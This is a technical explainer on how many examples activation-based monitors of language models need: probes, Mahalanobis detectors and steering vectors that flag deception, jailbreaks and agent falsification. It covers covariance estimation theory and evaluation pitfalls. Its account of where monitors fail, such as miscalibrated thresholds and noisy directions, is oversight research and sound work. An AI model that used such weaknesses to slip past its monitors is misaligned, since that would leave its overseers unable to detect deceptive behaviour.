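# How Many Samples Activation-Based Monitors Need to Be Trustworthy

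## What activation monitors estimate, and from how many examples

Activation-based monitors are small classifiers and anomaly detectors that read a language model's internal state while it runs. Developers use them to flag deception, attempted misuse, and inputs unlike those the model normally receives.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of d numbers for every token, called the token's activation. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that d, the activation's dimension, is 4,096 in Llama-3-8B. Most simple monitors need one activation per text, so developers use the last token's activation or average the activations of all tokens.

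Activation monitors are attractive because they cost little to run. The model already computes the activations, and a simple monitor only has to take a weighted sum of them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that a second language model that reads every exchange can double the cost of running the first. *Activation Monitoring* reports that simple activation monitors compete with strong text classifiers on accuracy and false alarms.

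Developers can train a monitoring probe on tens to hundreds of labelled examples, but how many it needs is still an open question, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026). An activation has thousands of entries, so developers often have fewer training examples than dimensions to fit.

### Probes, Mahalanobis detectors and steering vectors

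A linear probe scores an activation x by a weighted sum of its entries:

score(x) = w·x + b

Here w is a list of d weights and b is a constant. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method, computes the weights in one step:

w = S⁻¹(x̄₁ − x̄₀)

The vector x̄₁ is the mean activation of the examples that have the property of interest, such as deception, and x̄₀ is the mean of those that lack it. S is the estimated within-class covariance matrix, a d-by-d table with the variance of each activation entry on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of entries elsewhere. Σ is the true matrix that S estimates.

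To see what S⁻¹ does, suppose an activation has two uncorrelated entries. The class means differ by 2 in the first entry and by 1 in the second, and the variances within each class are 4 and 0.25. Multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each difference by its variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 4. The second entry gets eight times the weight of the first, even though its means are only half as far apart, because it varies much less within each class.

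Logistic regression instead chooses the w and b that make the observed labels most probable when the probability of the property is 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)). It doesn't compute a covariance matrix, but the covariance still affects the result. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proves that if both classes follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same Σ, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the same direction as linear discriminant analysis. With little data, the two methods can give different directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that when there are fewer examples than dimensions and a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly, a logistic probe approaches the boundary with the widest gap on either side as the penalty on large weights shrinks to zero.

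A Mahalanobis detector needs no examples of bad behaviour. It measures how far an activation lies from the mean x̄ of ordinary ones:

D²(x) = (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄)

In the two-entry example, an input 2 units from the mean in the first entry has a squared distance of 1, while one 2 units away in the second has a squared distance of 16. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) fits the mean and covariance on a trusted set of inputs and scores new inputs by this distance. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distance to catch failures that a safety classifier's training data did not cover. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* applies a variant to the changes between layers that needs less computation because it uses only the variances.

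A steering vector is the difference between the mean activations of two classes, v = x̄₁ − x̄₀. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes how to compute it from contrasting sets of prompts. Adding a multiple of v to the activations pushes the model's behaviour towards class 1. The vector can also score inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) projects activations onto the line through the two means to measure how well the classes separate along it.

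The usual measure of such separation is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. If both classes in the two-entry example are Gaussian, the AUROC is 0.94 for the covariance-adjusted weights and 0.81 for the plain difference of means. The gap can be wider in real activations. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three language models and measured AUROCs of 0.96–0.98 for the best covariance-adjusted direction and 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means.

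### Counting what the data must supply

The mean of d-dimensional activations has d entries. Their covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, or 8,390,656 when d = 4,096.

| Monitor | What the examples must supply | Numbers to estimate at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, discriminant analysis | two means and one covariance matrix | 8,398,848 |
| Linear probe, logistic regression | the weights and the constant, directly | 4,097 |
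| Mahalanobis detector | one mean and one covariance matrix | 8,394,752 |
| Steering vector | two means | 8,192 |

The count for logistic regression flatters it somewhat, since the best weights depend on the covariance whether or not anyone writes the matrix down.

A monitor with d = 4,096 dimensions, fitted on n = 8,192 independent examples, has a dimension-to-sample ratio γ = d/n of 0.5. A probe or steering vector would use 4,096 examples from each class, and a Mahalanobis detector would use 8,192 ordinary inputs. Each entry of a class mean is then an average of 4,096 numbers. The whole sample contains about 33.6 million numbers, or four for every distinct entry of the covariance matrix. With twice as many examples as dimensions, S has an inverse, but its errors are still large.

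Published monitors often have less data. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) fitted a logistic probe for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) on 1,600 prompts, so γ was about 2.6 for the Llama-3-8B model in the study. When γ is 1 or more, S has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker, who had fewer examples than dimensions, added a multiple of the identity matrix to S before inverting it. This is a form of shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix.

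The total sample size n can also be large when one class has few examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with as few as 1 to 10 positive examples and up to 1,750 negative ones. If both classes vary equally, 10 positives and 1,750 negatives estimate the difference between the class means about as precisely as 20 of each would, because almost all of the error comes from the mean of the 10 positives.

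### From a score to an alarm

To turn scores into alarms, developers choose a threshold and flag every input that scores above it. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the monitor flags. Tehabsim and colleagues set their thresholds in the standard way, by scoring a set of benign prompts and taking the value that only 5% of them exceeded, or 1% for a stricter setting.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still catch few positive cases at a strict threshold, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no operator would accept. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the positive cases at a threshold meant to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold meant to flag 1%.

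### Data for fitting, for the threshold and for testing

A published sample size may refer to the examples used to fit the monitor, set its threshold, or test it. Tehabsim and colleagues count these separately, with 1,600 prompts to fit their probe, either 200 or about 1,000 to set the threshold, and 500 real-user prompts to measure false positives. A 5% threshold based on 200 prompts depends on roughly the ten highest scores, however many prompts were used to fit the probe.

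Test data must be held out, meaning that they play no part in fitting the monitor, choosing its settings or placing its threshold. Choosing settings and a threshold also requires labelled data, which headline sample counts tend to omit. Checkervarty fitted probes on as few as 10 synthetic conversations, but decided when to stop training by checking each probe against a separate development set of 290 to 1,908 conversations, depending on the concept. A "10-sample" probe therefore required at least 300 labelled conversations. Tyagi and Heimersheim used no development set for their main results, reasoning that a developer with only a handful of positive examples could not spare any for it.

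Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 random starting points, kept the one that did best on validation data, and used the same data to choose the threshold. The training, validation and test sets shared no prompts. The best of the 100 on the test set was often much better than the one they had picked, so choosing on the test set would have inflated the reported performance.

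### Why rows in a dataset can overstate the sample

The statistical theory of means and covariances assumes independent examples. Tokens from one prompt are not independent, because they share a topic and a writer, and the model computes each activation partly from the tokens before it. A thousand tokens from one prompt therefore provide a lot of information about that prompt but little about how prompts differ. Paraphrases of a single template have the same problem to a lesser degree.

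Survey statisticians have a standard correction, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies to safety benchmarks built from templates. If n examples come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between members of a group, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Every example counts in full when ρ = 0, and each group counts as a single example when ρ = 1. Kaur works through a case with groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, which gives a divisor of 3.4. Dividing the earlier 8,192 examples by 3.4 leaves about 2,400 and raises γ from 0.5 to 1.7. The dataset still has more rows than dimensions, so S will normally have an inverse and the software will run without reporting a problem.

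The formula describes the variance of the mean of one quantity, but an activation has thousands of entries, each with its own ρ, so a single corrected n is a rough guide. The correction can still be large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for groups of related questions made standard errors up to three times larger. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, a threefold increase is equivalent to having one-ninth as many independent examples.

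Large datasets need the same check. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes the FIBS collection, which has 163,016 transcripts from 28 families. About 76% of the transcripts come from existing datasets with follow-up questions added. In one such family, the first answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive, so one original question can yield four kinds of transcript.

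Related rows also make held-out tests misleading when some land in the training set and others in the test set. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) traced suspiciously high held-out accuracy to near-identical activations from short or templated responses, which a probe could match without learning anything general. Related rows can also make accuracy too low. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), each example existed as two near-copies with opposite labels. A random split by row gave an accuracy of 0.244, well below chance, while keeping the copies together gave 0.56. Splitting by group avoids these errors. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail* (2026) does this with 680 sentences built from 340 template contexts, so that no context appears in both training and test data.

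### Four meanings of "trustworthy"

The number of examples a monitor needs depends on what people want to trust it for. They may want it to be nearly as accurate as any probe of its type could be at the chosen layer. Checkervarty estimated this ceiling by training and testing the same type of probe on the evaluation data with cross-validation, and found an AUROC of about 0.98 for all three concepts. A probe that falls well short of this ceiling has a problem with its fitting data. If the ceiling itself is low, more examples will not help, and the developer has to try another layer or another kind of monitor.

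Whether a monitor's reported performance is reliable is a separate question from how well the monitor works. A reliable figure requires enough independent test examples, and the team must not have used them to make choices during development.

Operators usually care most that a threshold's false positive rate in use matches the rate it was set for. Tehabsim and colleagues set their probes' thresholds for 5% false positives on 200 curated instructions, but the probes flagged 12–20% of benign prompts from real users, depending on the language model. The small size of the calibration set was probably not the main cause, because for another detector in the same study, calibrating on 200 real-user prompts gave a lower false positive rate than calibrating on 200 curated ones. More curated prompts would have made the threshold more precise but still wrong for real users' prompts.

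Finally, a researcher who steers with a direction or interprets it wants a second sample to yield nearly the same direction. Agreement is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared steering vectors from small samples with a reference built from 500 samples, across 36 datasets. Most datasets passed 0.9 with 100 samples and 0.95 with 150. The small samples came from the same 500, which raises the similarity, so two separate samples of 150 would agree less well. A reproducible direction can also be a poor detector, as the difference of means was in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. Conversely, two probes with visibly different weights can rank inputs almost identically if they differ only in directions along which the activations barely vary.

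## Theory: estimating a covariance matrix when dimensions rival samples

A d × d covariance matrix Σ describes how widely activations spread in every direction, including directions that mix many entries of the activation vector. The variance along a unit vector u is uᵀΣu. The matrix has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and the components of the activations along them are uncorrelated. The variance along each eigenvector is its eigenvalue.

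Suppose an activation has two entries, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The entries mostly rise and fall together, so the variance is 1.8 along the direction where they are equal and 0.2 along the direction where they are opposite. These variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and they add up to its trace, 2, which is the total variance. Inverting the matrix keeps the two directions and replaces the eigenvalues with their reciprocals, 0.56 and 5. The inverse, S⁻¹, gives the most weight to the directions with the least variance, so a monitor that uses it depends on good estimates of very small variances.

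### Accurate entries, wrong eigenvalues

In the simplest case, Σ is the identity matrix I, so every entry of the activation has variance 1, no two entries are correlated, and all the eigenvalues equal 1. With d = 4,096 and n = 8,192 Gaussian examples, each off-diagonal entry of S has a standard error of 1/√n, or about 0.011. Checked one entry at a time, S looks like an excellent estimate.

The eigenvalues are much less accurate than the entries. The squared errors of all d² entries add up to about d²/n, which is 2,048. When Σ = I, the squared errors of the eigenvalues have exactly the same sum, but there are only 4,096 eigenvalues, so their average squared error is about 0.5, which is d/n, or γ. A typical eigenvalue is off by about 0.7, or 64 times the error of a typical entry.

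These errors make the largest eigenvalues of S too large and the smallest too small. The leading eigenvector of S is the direction in which the sample varied most. With thousands of dimensions, there are always some directions in which the sample varied far more than the true covariance implies, and others in which it varied far less. Bun, Bouchaud and Potters (2016), in *Cleaning large Correlation Matrices*, note that this bias does not appear in classical statistics because d is kept fixed while n grows, and in that limit the eigenvalues of S converge to the true ones. When d grows along with n, they stay wrong however large n becomes.

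### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Marchenko and Pastur worked out the pattern in 1967. Their law describes the limit in which d and n both grow while d/n approaches a fixed γ, the same setting and notation as in *ePCA* (2016). For Σ = I and γ up to 1, the eigenvalues of S spread over the interval from λ₋ = (1 − √γ)² to λ₊ = (1 + √γ)², with density

f(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγλ)

| γ | Examples at d = 4,096 | Smallest eigenvalue of S | Largest eigenvalue of S | Average inflation of S⁻¹ |
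|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 409,600 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 40,960 | 0.47 | 1.73 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 8,192 | 0.09 | 2.91 | 2 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 0 | 4 | no inverse |

The data vary equally in all directions, so the true value of every eigenvalue in the table is 1. With two examples per dimension, the largest estimated eigenvalue is 34 times the smallest. With a hundred examples per dimension, the largest and smallest estimates are each still off by about 20%.

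The law also applies to non-Gaussian data. Bun and colleagues describe it as valid for a very broad range of random processes, and report that most eigenvalues of stock-market correlation matrices roughly match it, even though stock returns are clearly not Gaussian. It does require independent examples, so for prompts built from shared templates, the relevant γ is larger and is calculated from the effective sample size.

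### What happens when S is inverted

At γ = 1 the smallest eigenvalue reaches zero. Hartlap, Simon and Schneider (2006), in *Why your model parameter confidences might be too optimistic*, prove that S has no inverse once d exceeds n − 1. Their proof uses the fact that n examples span at most n − 1 dimensions after subtracting the sample mean. If d is larger, some direction is perpendicular to all the centered examples, so the sample has no variance along it and inverting S would mean dividing by zero. The 1,600 prompts that Tehabsim and colleagues used for their jailbreak probe would leave at least 2,498 of Llama-3-8B's 4,096 dimensions with no variance within the two classes.

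In this situation, some software returns a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros unchanged. The monitor then ignores every direction in which the sample does not vary. Hartlap and colleagues tested this in simulations with three covariance matrices and found that the bias depended heavily on the matrix. They strongly advise against using the pseudo-inverse.

When γ is below 1, the estimated covariance matrix has an inverse, but that inverse is too large on average. *Fundamental Limits of Stability Inference in High-Dimensional Complex Systems* (2026) explains why with a single variance. Underestimating the variance raises its reciprocal more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Suppose the true variance is 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The estimate is right on average, but its reciprocal is either 2 or 0.67, which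 averages 1.33 instead of 1.

For matrices, Hartlap and colleagues give the exact result for Gaussian data with an estimated mean:

average of S⁻¹ = (n − 1)/(n − d − 2) × Σ⁻¹

For large d and n, the factor is close to 1/(1 − γ). It is 2 in the worked case of d = 4,096 and n = 8,192, and 10 at γ = 0.9. The formula holds for any Σ, whether the variance is spread evenly or concentrated in a few directions.

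A developer can make S⁻¹ correct on average by multiplying it by (n − d − 2)/(n − 1). This fixes the scale of a monitor's scores but leaves their ranking unchanged, because every squared distance, or every probe weight, shrinks by the same factor. Rescaling cannot fix the more serious problem, which is that the S⁻¹ from any single sample gives some directions far too much weight and others too little.

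Most of the excess comes from the smallest eigenvalues. When Σ = I and γ = 0.5, the largest eigenvalue of S is 2.91 and the smallest is 0.086. Their reciprocals should both be 1, but they are 0.34 and 11.7. Under the Marchenko–Pastur density, about a fifth of the eigenvalues lie below 0.33, and these contribute more than half of the trace of S⁻¹. The inverse therefore gives the most weight to directions whose sample variance is low mainly because the sample was small.

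### Do concentrated activations need fewer examples?

Real activations are far from isotropic, meaning their variance differs greatly between directions. If a few directions account for most of the variance, the effective number of dimensions could be much smaller than 4,096, and the problem may be easier than the full dimension count suggests.

Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, prove a version of this. Write λmax for the largest eigenvalue of Σ and t for the ratio trace Σ/λmax. If one direction carried all the variance, t would be 1, and if all directions shared it equally, t would be d. For Gaussian data with a known mean, the expected size of the largest error that S makes about the variance in any direction is, up to a constant factor,

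λmax × max(√(t/n), t/n)

Koltchinskii and Lounici point out that an older bound, which has d in place of t, is sharp only for isotropic data. Their own bound does not contain the dimension.

A small t can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that, in activations from nine true-or-false tasks, a single direction accounted for 27% of the variance on average, which makes t about 4 or less. With t = 4 and n = 8,192, the error is around 2% of λmax. With 400 examples, it would be around 10%, again ignoring the constant. On this measure, a few hundred prompts are enough for a good estimate of the covariance matrix.

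But the bound is relative to the largest eigenvalue, so it guarantees good estimates only for the large variances, and the inverse depends mostly on the small ones. If λmax is 100, a 2% bound allows an error of 2 in any direction. A direction with a true variance of 0.1 could then have an estimated variance of 0.01. Its reciprocal would be 100 instead of 10, and S⁻¹ would give that direction ten times the weight it should have.

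To invert a covariance estimate safely, its error in every direction must be small relative to the true variance in that direction. *Affine Invariant Covariance Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Ostrovskii and Rudi, 2019) shows that the error of S on this stricter measure scales with √(rank(Σ)/n), up to a logarithmic factor. The rank counts every direction with nonzero variance, however small, so it can be as large as d.

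Rescaling the data shows why concentration doesn't help. Multiplying every activation by Σ^(−1/2) stretches or squeezes each main direction until its variance is 1. The covariance of the rescaled activations is the identity matrix, so their estimated eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law in the table above. These eigenvalues are the ratios of estimated to true variance in the original data. At γ = 0.5, S therefore understates the variance in some direction by a factor of nearly 12, whatever the shape of Σ. To keep the worst understatement to 10% at d = 4,096, a developer would need about 1.56 million independent examples.

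There are useful cases between these extremes. Ostrovskii and Rudi also consider shrinkage that adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue. Errors in variances much smaller than λ then matter little, and the number of examples required grows with the count

Σⱼ λⱼ/(λⱼ + λ)

where Σⱼ means a sum over all the eigenvalues λⱼ of the covariance matrix. A direction with variance far above λ adds almost 1 to the count, and one far below adds almost nothing.

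To see how quickly the count can grow, consider eigenvalues that fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the activations of feed-forward layers with power laws of this kind, although the exponent of 2 here is only an example. At d = 4,096 the counts are:

| λ as a share of the largest eigenvalue | Directions that count |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 15 |
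| 0.0001 | 154 |
| 0.000001 | 1,331 |
| 0 | 4,096 |

For this matrix, t is only 1.6. A modest sample is enough to estimate the directions with large variance, but inverting S without shrinkage requires estimating all 4,096 directions. The number of samples needed depends on how small the variances are in the directions that distinguish the inputs of interest.

### Why small samples make activations look simpler

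Claims that activations are low-dimensional usually rest on an estimate of the effective dimension,

r = (trace Σ)²/trace Σ²

also known as the participation ratio. If k directions share the variance equally and the rest have none, r = k. It is always at least as large as t, because it takes the whole spectrum into account instead of only the largest eigenvalue.

Researchers normally compute r by putting S in place of Σ, and the result is too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that when the data include all d entries of each activation, the estimate r̂ approximately satisfies

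1/r̂ = 1/r + 1/n

A true effective dimension of 100 looks like 50 when estimated from 100 examples and like 91 when estimated from 1,000. With 100 examples, even a true value of 1,000 looks like 91, so we cannot use a small sample to distinguish moderately complex data from highly complex data.

The bias comes from comparing examples with themselves. Ignoring the subtraction of the mean, trace S² is the average of (xᵢ·xⱼ)² over all pairs of examples i and j. Pairs of different examples average trace Σ², which is the correct value. But the average also includes n pairs in which i = j, where the term is the fourth power of the example's length, or about (trace Σ)². These are 1/n of all pairs, so they add about (trace Σ)²/n. Dividing by (trace Σ)² gives the formula.

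In the worked case with Σ = I, the true r is 4,096, and the formula gives an estimate of 2,731 from 8,192 examples. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the same estimate, because under it the eigenvalues of S have mean 1 and mean square 1.5, and 4,096/1.5 is 2,731.

The formula assumes that r and n are large and that all activations have similar lengths. If a few activations are much longer than the rest, they dominate the sums and the bias is worse. In an extreme case where a tenth of the examples account for all the squared length, an effective dimension of 100 would look like 9 at n = 100.

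Chun and colleagues correct the bias by averaging only over products of distinct examples in both the numerator and the denominator of r. Subtracting the mean properly requires products of up to four different examples, so the method needs at least four examples. A small bias remains because a ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased. On simulated data with a true dimension of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

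They also tested it on a Llama 3 base model with 4,096-dimensional activations, using the last-token activations of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. They drew random subsets of the sentences 50 times and estimated the dimension of each language separately. The usual estimate rose with the number of sentences, while the corrected one hardly changed. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48, the usual estimate was much too low at every layer, though it still showed which layers had higher dimensions than others. Nobody knows the true dimension of these activations, so this test shows only that the corrected estimate is stable. The evidence that it is accurate comes from the simulations.

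### Measured spectra

In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) compared six models from three families, estimating each covariance matrix from 20,000 token positions in Wikipedia text. The figures below are for each model's final layer.

| Model | Dimension d | Effective dimension r | Directions holding 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 1.4 | 2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 1.17 | 1 |
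| Pythia-70m | 512 | 113 | 309 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 23 | 335 |
| Qwen3 | 1,024 | 31 | 456 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 19 | 723 |

Small samples cannot explain values this low. At n = 20,000, the correction would raise Pythia's 113 to about 114. Tokens from the same article are not independent, but even if the sample were equivalent to only 1,000 independent examples, the correction would raise the figure only to about 127. The layer matters more than the correction. In the middle layers of the three Qwen models, r was between 1.02 and 1.09, so one direction held nearly all the variance.

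Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, seem to contradict this. They measured an effective rank of 3,611 out of 4,096 for 10 million activations from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the gap comes from how effective rank is defined. Their measure is based on the entropy of the standard deviations along the main directions, while r is based on squared variances. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that entropy-based measures are more sensitive to the many small eigenvalues. The power-law matrix above has an r of 2.5 but an entropy-based rank of about 430. Wang and colleagues also excluded the token that begins each text and rare activations of extreme length, either of which can add a lot of variance to one direction.

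Their most useful result for inverting S is that every standard deviation in that layer was more than 1% of the largest. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore more than a ten-thousandth of the largest. The matrix has full rank, so Ostrovskii and Rudi's stricter requirement applies with all 4,096 dimensions.

The choice of text also changes the spectrum. In a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues measured an effective rank of 3,140 on Chinese text and 2,000 on computer code. A monitor's training prompts may cover a much narrower range than either, so a developer cannot assume that a published effective dimension applies to them.

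Measurements across prompts need more caution than measurements across millions of tokens. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, took one activation per prompt in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, removed the directions most closely tied to the next token, and found effective dimensions of 28 to 64 in what remained. Such estimates fall further below the true value when there are fewer prompts. An estimate of 50 implies a true value of about 53 if it comes from 1,000 prompts, and about 100 if it comes from 100.

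*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) pooled every token and layer in six models with around 5,000 dimensions. Thirty directions held 40–90% of the variance, depending on the model. Even at 90%, the remaining 10% of the variance lies in thousands of other directions.

### What the small directions contain

Low-variance directions contain much of what a language model uses to predict text, so a developer who discards them to avoid estimating them loses more than noise. Quemy projected GPT-2 small's final activations onto their 32 highest-variance directions, which held about 99% of the variance. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 29 to 269. All six models in the study needed 70–90% of their dimensions to stay within 5% of their original perplexity. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found a similar effect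 in GPT-2, where keeping 256 of the 768 directions preserved about 99.9% of the variance but still left perplexity at 145.

Predicting the next token takes more information than recognising deception or misuse, so these results don't prove that a monitor needs the low-variance directions. The evidence from truthfulness is mixed. In five of the nine tasks in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions*, a truth probe's direction held only about 1% of the variance or less. The leading direction in those tasks held 28–43%, but an average direction among 4,096 would hold just 0.02%. A moderate sample is easily enough to estimate a direction with 1% of the variance. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that the low-variance directions matter too, since adjusting for covariance raised the AUROC for truthfulness and sentiment well above that of the plain difference of means.

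## Theory: steering vectors and the error in a difference of means

A steering vector is easier to estimate than a probe or a Mahalanobis detector because it is a difference between two averages and doesn't require the inverse covariance matrix S⁻¹, which is inaccurate when small variances are badly estimated. Its accuracy depends mainly on the total variance of the activations, the distance between the class means and the number of examples.

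### Noise in the two means

Let δ be the true difference between the class means, and v the difference measured from n₁ examples of class 1 and n₀ of class 0. Each entry of a class mean is an average of independent numbers, so its error has a variance equal to that entry's variance divided by the number of examples. Over all d entries, these variances add up to trace Σ/n₁ for class 1 and trace Σ/n₀ for class 0. The errors of the two means are independent, so the expected squared length of the total error, v − δ, is

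noise = trace Σ × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

Adding examples to one class shrinks only that class's term in the error. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied vectors that separate examples of a concept, such as striped images, from random examples. They kept the concept examples fixed, drew N random ones, and proved that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N for a difference of means and for several trained classifiers. This variance leaves out the error from the concept examples. A typical concept in one widely used image dataset has only about 50 examples. If trace Σ is 20 times ‖δ‖², those 50 examples contribute noise of 0.4‖δ‖², however many random examples the developer adds.

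When the variance is spread over many directions, the error is nearly perpendicular to δ. The two then form the short sides of a right triangle with v as the longest side, so the cosine similarity between v and the true direction is approximately

cosine = 1/√(1 + noise/‖δ‖²)

With 50 concept examples, the cosine therefore cannot rise above about 0.85.

The approximation is worse when a few directions dominate. For Gaussian activations, the squared error in a single sample typically differs from its expected value by a fraction √(2/r), where r is the effective dimension, which is 20% at r = 50. In the middle layers of the Qwen models that Quemy measured, r was close to 1, so the error depends mostly on random variation along one direction and can be much smaller or larger in a single sample than the formula predicts.

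### Sample size for a target cosine

With equal classes, solving for the number of examples that gives a cosine of c yields

n per class = 2 × (trace Σ/‖δ‖²) × c²/(1 − c²)

If trace Σ/‖δ‖² = 20, the estimated direction needs about 370 examples per class to reach a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction, which still leaves the two 18 degrees apart.

| Target cosine | trace Σ/‖δ‖² = 5 | trace Σ/‖δ‖² = 20 | trace Σ/‖δ‖² = 80 |
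|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 18 | 71 | 284 |
| 0.90 | 43 | 171 | 682 |
| 0.95 | 93 | 370 | 1,481 |
| 0.99 | 493 | 1,970 | 7,880 |

The class means in each column are half as far apart as those in the column to its left, which quadruples the number of examples needed per class. Raising the target from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies that number by about five.

The dimension d affects the error only through the total variance, trace Σ. In the worked case, with 4,096 examples per class, a ratio trace Σ/‖δ‖² of 20 gives a cosine of 0.995. If instead Σ = I and the class means are 2 apart, the ratio is 1,024. The true direction would separate these classes with an AUROC of 0.92, which is good for a monitor, but 4,096 examples per class would give a cosine of only 0.82. Reaching 0.95 would take about 19,000 per class.

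A developer has to estimate this ratio from data, and using ‖v‖² in place of ‖δ‖² makes the estimate too optimistic, because ‖v‖² exceeds ‖δ‖² on average by exactly the noise term. Suppose the true ratio is 20 and there are 40 examples per class. The noise term then equals ‖δ‖², so ‖v‖² is about twice ‖δ‖². The developer would calculate a ratio of about 10 and expect a cosine of 0.82, when the true cosine is 0.71.

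*High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions*, a 2026 review, gives the correction that Bai and Saranadasa proposed in 1996 as ‖v‖² − tr(S₁)/n₁ − tr(S₀)/n₀, where S₁ and S₀ are the covariance estimates of the two classes. Chen and Qin (2010) used the same idea to develop the test that is now standard, in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*. If the corrected value is near zero or negative, the sample is too small to show that the class means differ.

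Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested a closely related quantity, ‖v‖² divided by the sum of the two class traces. In synthetic activations with a known direction and 400 pairs per run, this quantity had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions. A strong link is expected from the formula, because at a fixed sample size the cosine depends only on the ratio of signal to variance. In six real models, the same quantity correlated at 0.69–0.82 with how strongly the vectors steered. That doesn't prove that sampling noise caused the weak steering, since a behaviour with a small δ may be hard to steer for other reasons.

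### Why matched pairs need fewer examples

Developers often build the two classes from matched pairs, such as the same question followed by two opposite answers. The steering vector is then the average of the n differences within pairs, and its noise is

noise = trace Σₚ/n

where Σₚ is the covariance matrix of those differences. If the two members of a pair have a correlation of ρ in every entry, trace Σₚ = 2(1 − ρ) trace Σ. Unrelated pairs have ρ = 0 and bring back the earlier formula. With ρ = 0.9, the 370 examples per class fall to 37 pairs, because the topic, wording and length of the question affect both activations in nearly the same way and cancel in the subtraction.

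The gain comes from the choice of prompts. Shuffling the pairs after collecting the activations leaves the steering vector unchanged, because the two means stay the same. But it makes the differences within pairs more variable, so a developer who calculated the noise from shuffled pairs would overestimate it.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* provides realistic values for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. On average, a pair difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the easiest behaviours to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. The average squared length of a pair difference is ‖δ‖² + trace Σₚ, so trace Σₚ/‖δ‖² is roughly 3 for the easiest behaviours and more than 15 for the hardest. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 then takes about 28 pairs at a ratio of 3 and 139 at a ratio of 15, which roughly matches the convergence measured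 in the same thesis.

Pairing cannot remove a difference that every pair shares. If the answer showing the behaviour is always option A, the vector will contain the difference between "A" and "B" as well as the behaviour, and adding pairs will only make the estimate of that mixture more precise. Bhattarai and Alhanai assigned the letters at random, which turns this difference into noise that averages out.

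### Checking a vector without knowing the true direction

Nobody knows δ for a real model, but two independent samples can show how noisy the estimates are. The errors of the two vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other as well as to δ, so for samples of equal size

cosine between the two estimates = 1/(1 + noise/‖δ‖²)

The cosine between two such estimates is the square of each estimate's cosine with the true direction. If two estimates have a cosine of 0.90 with each other, each therefore has a cosine of about 0.95 with the true direction.

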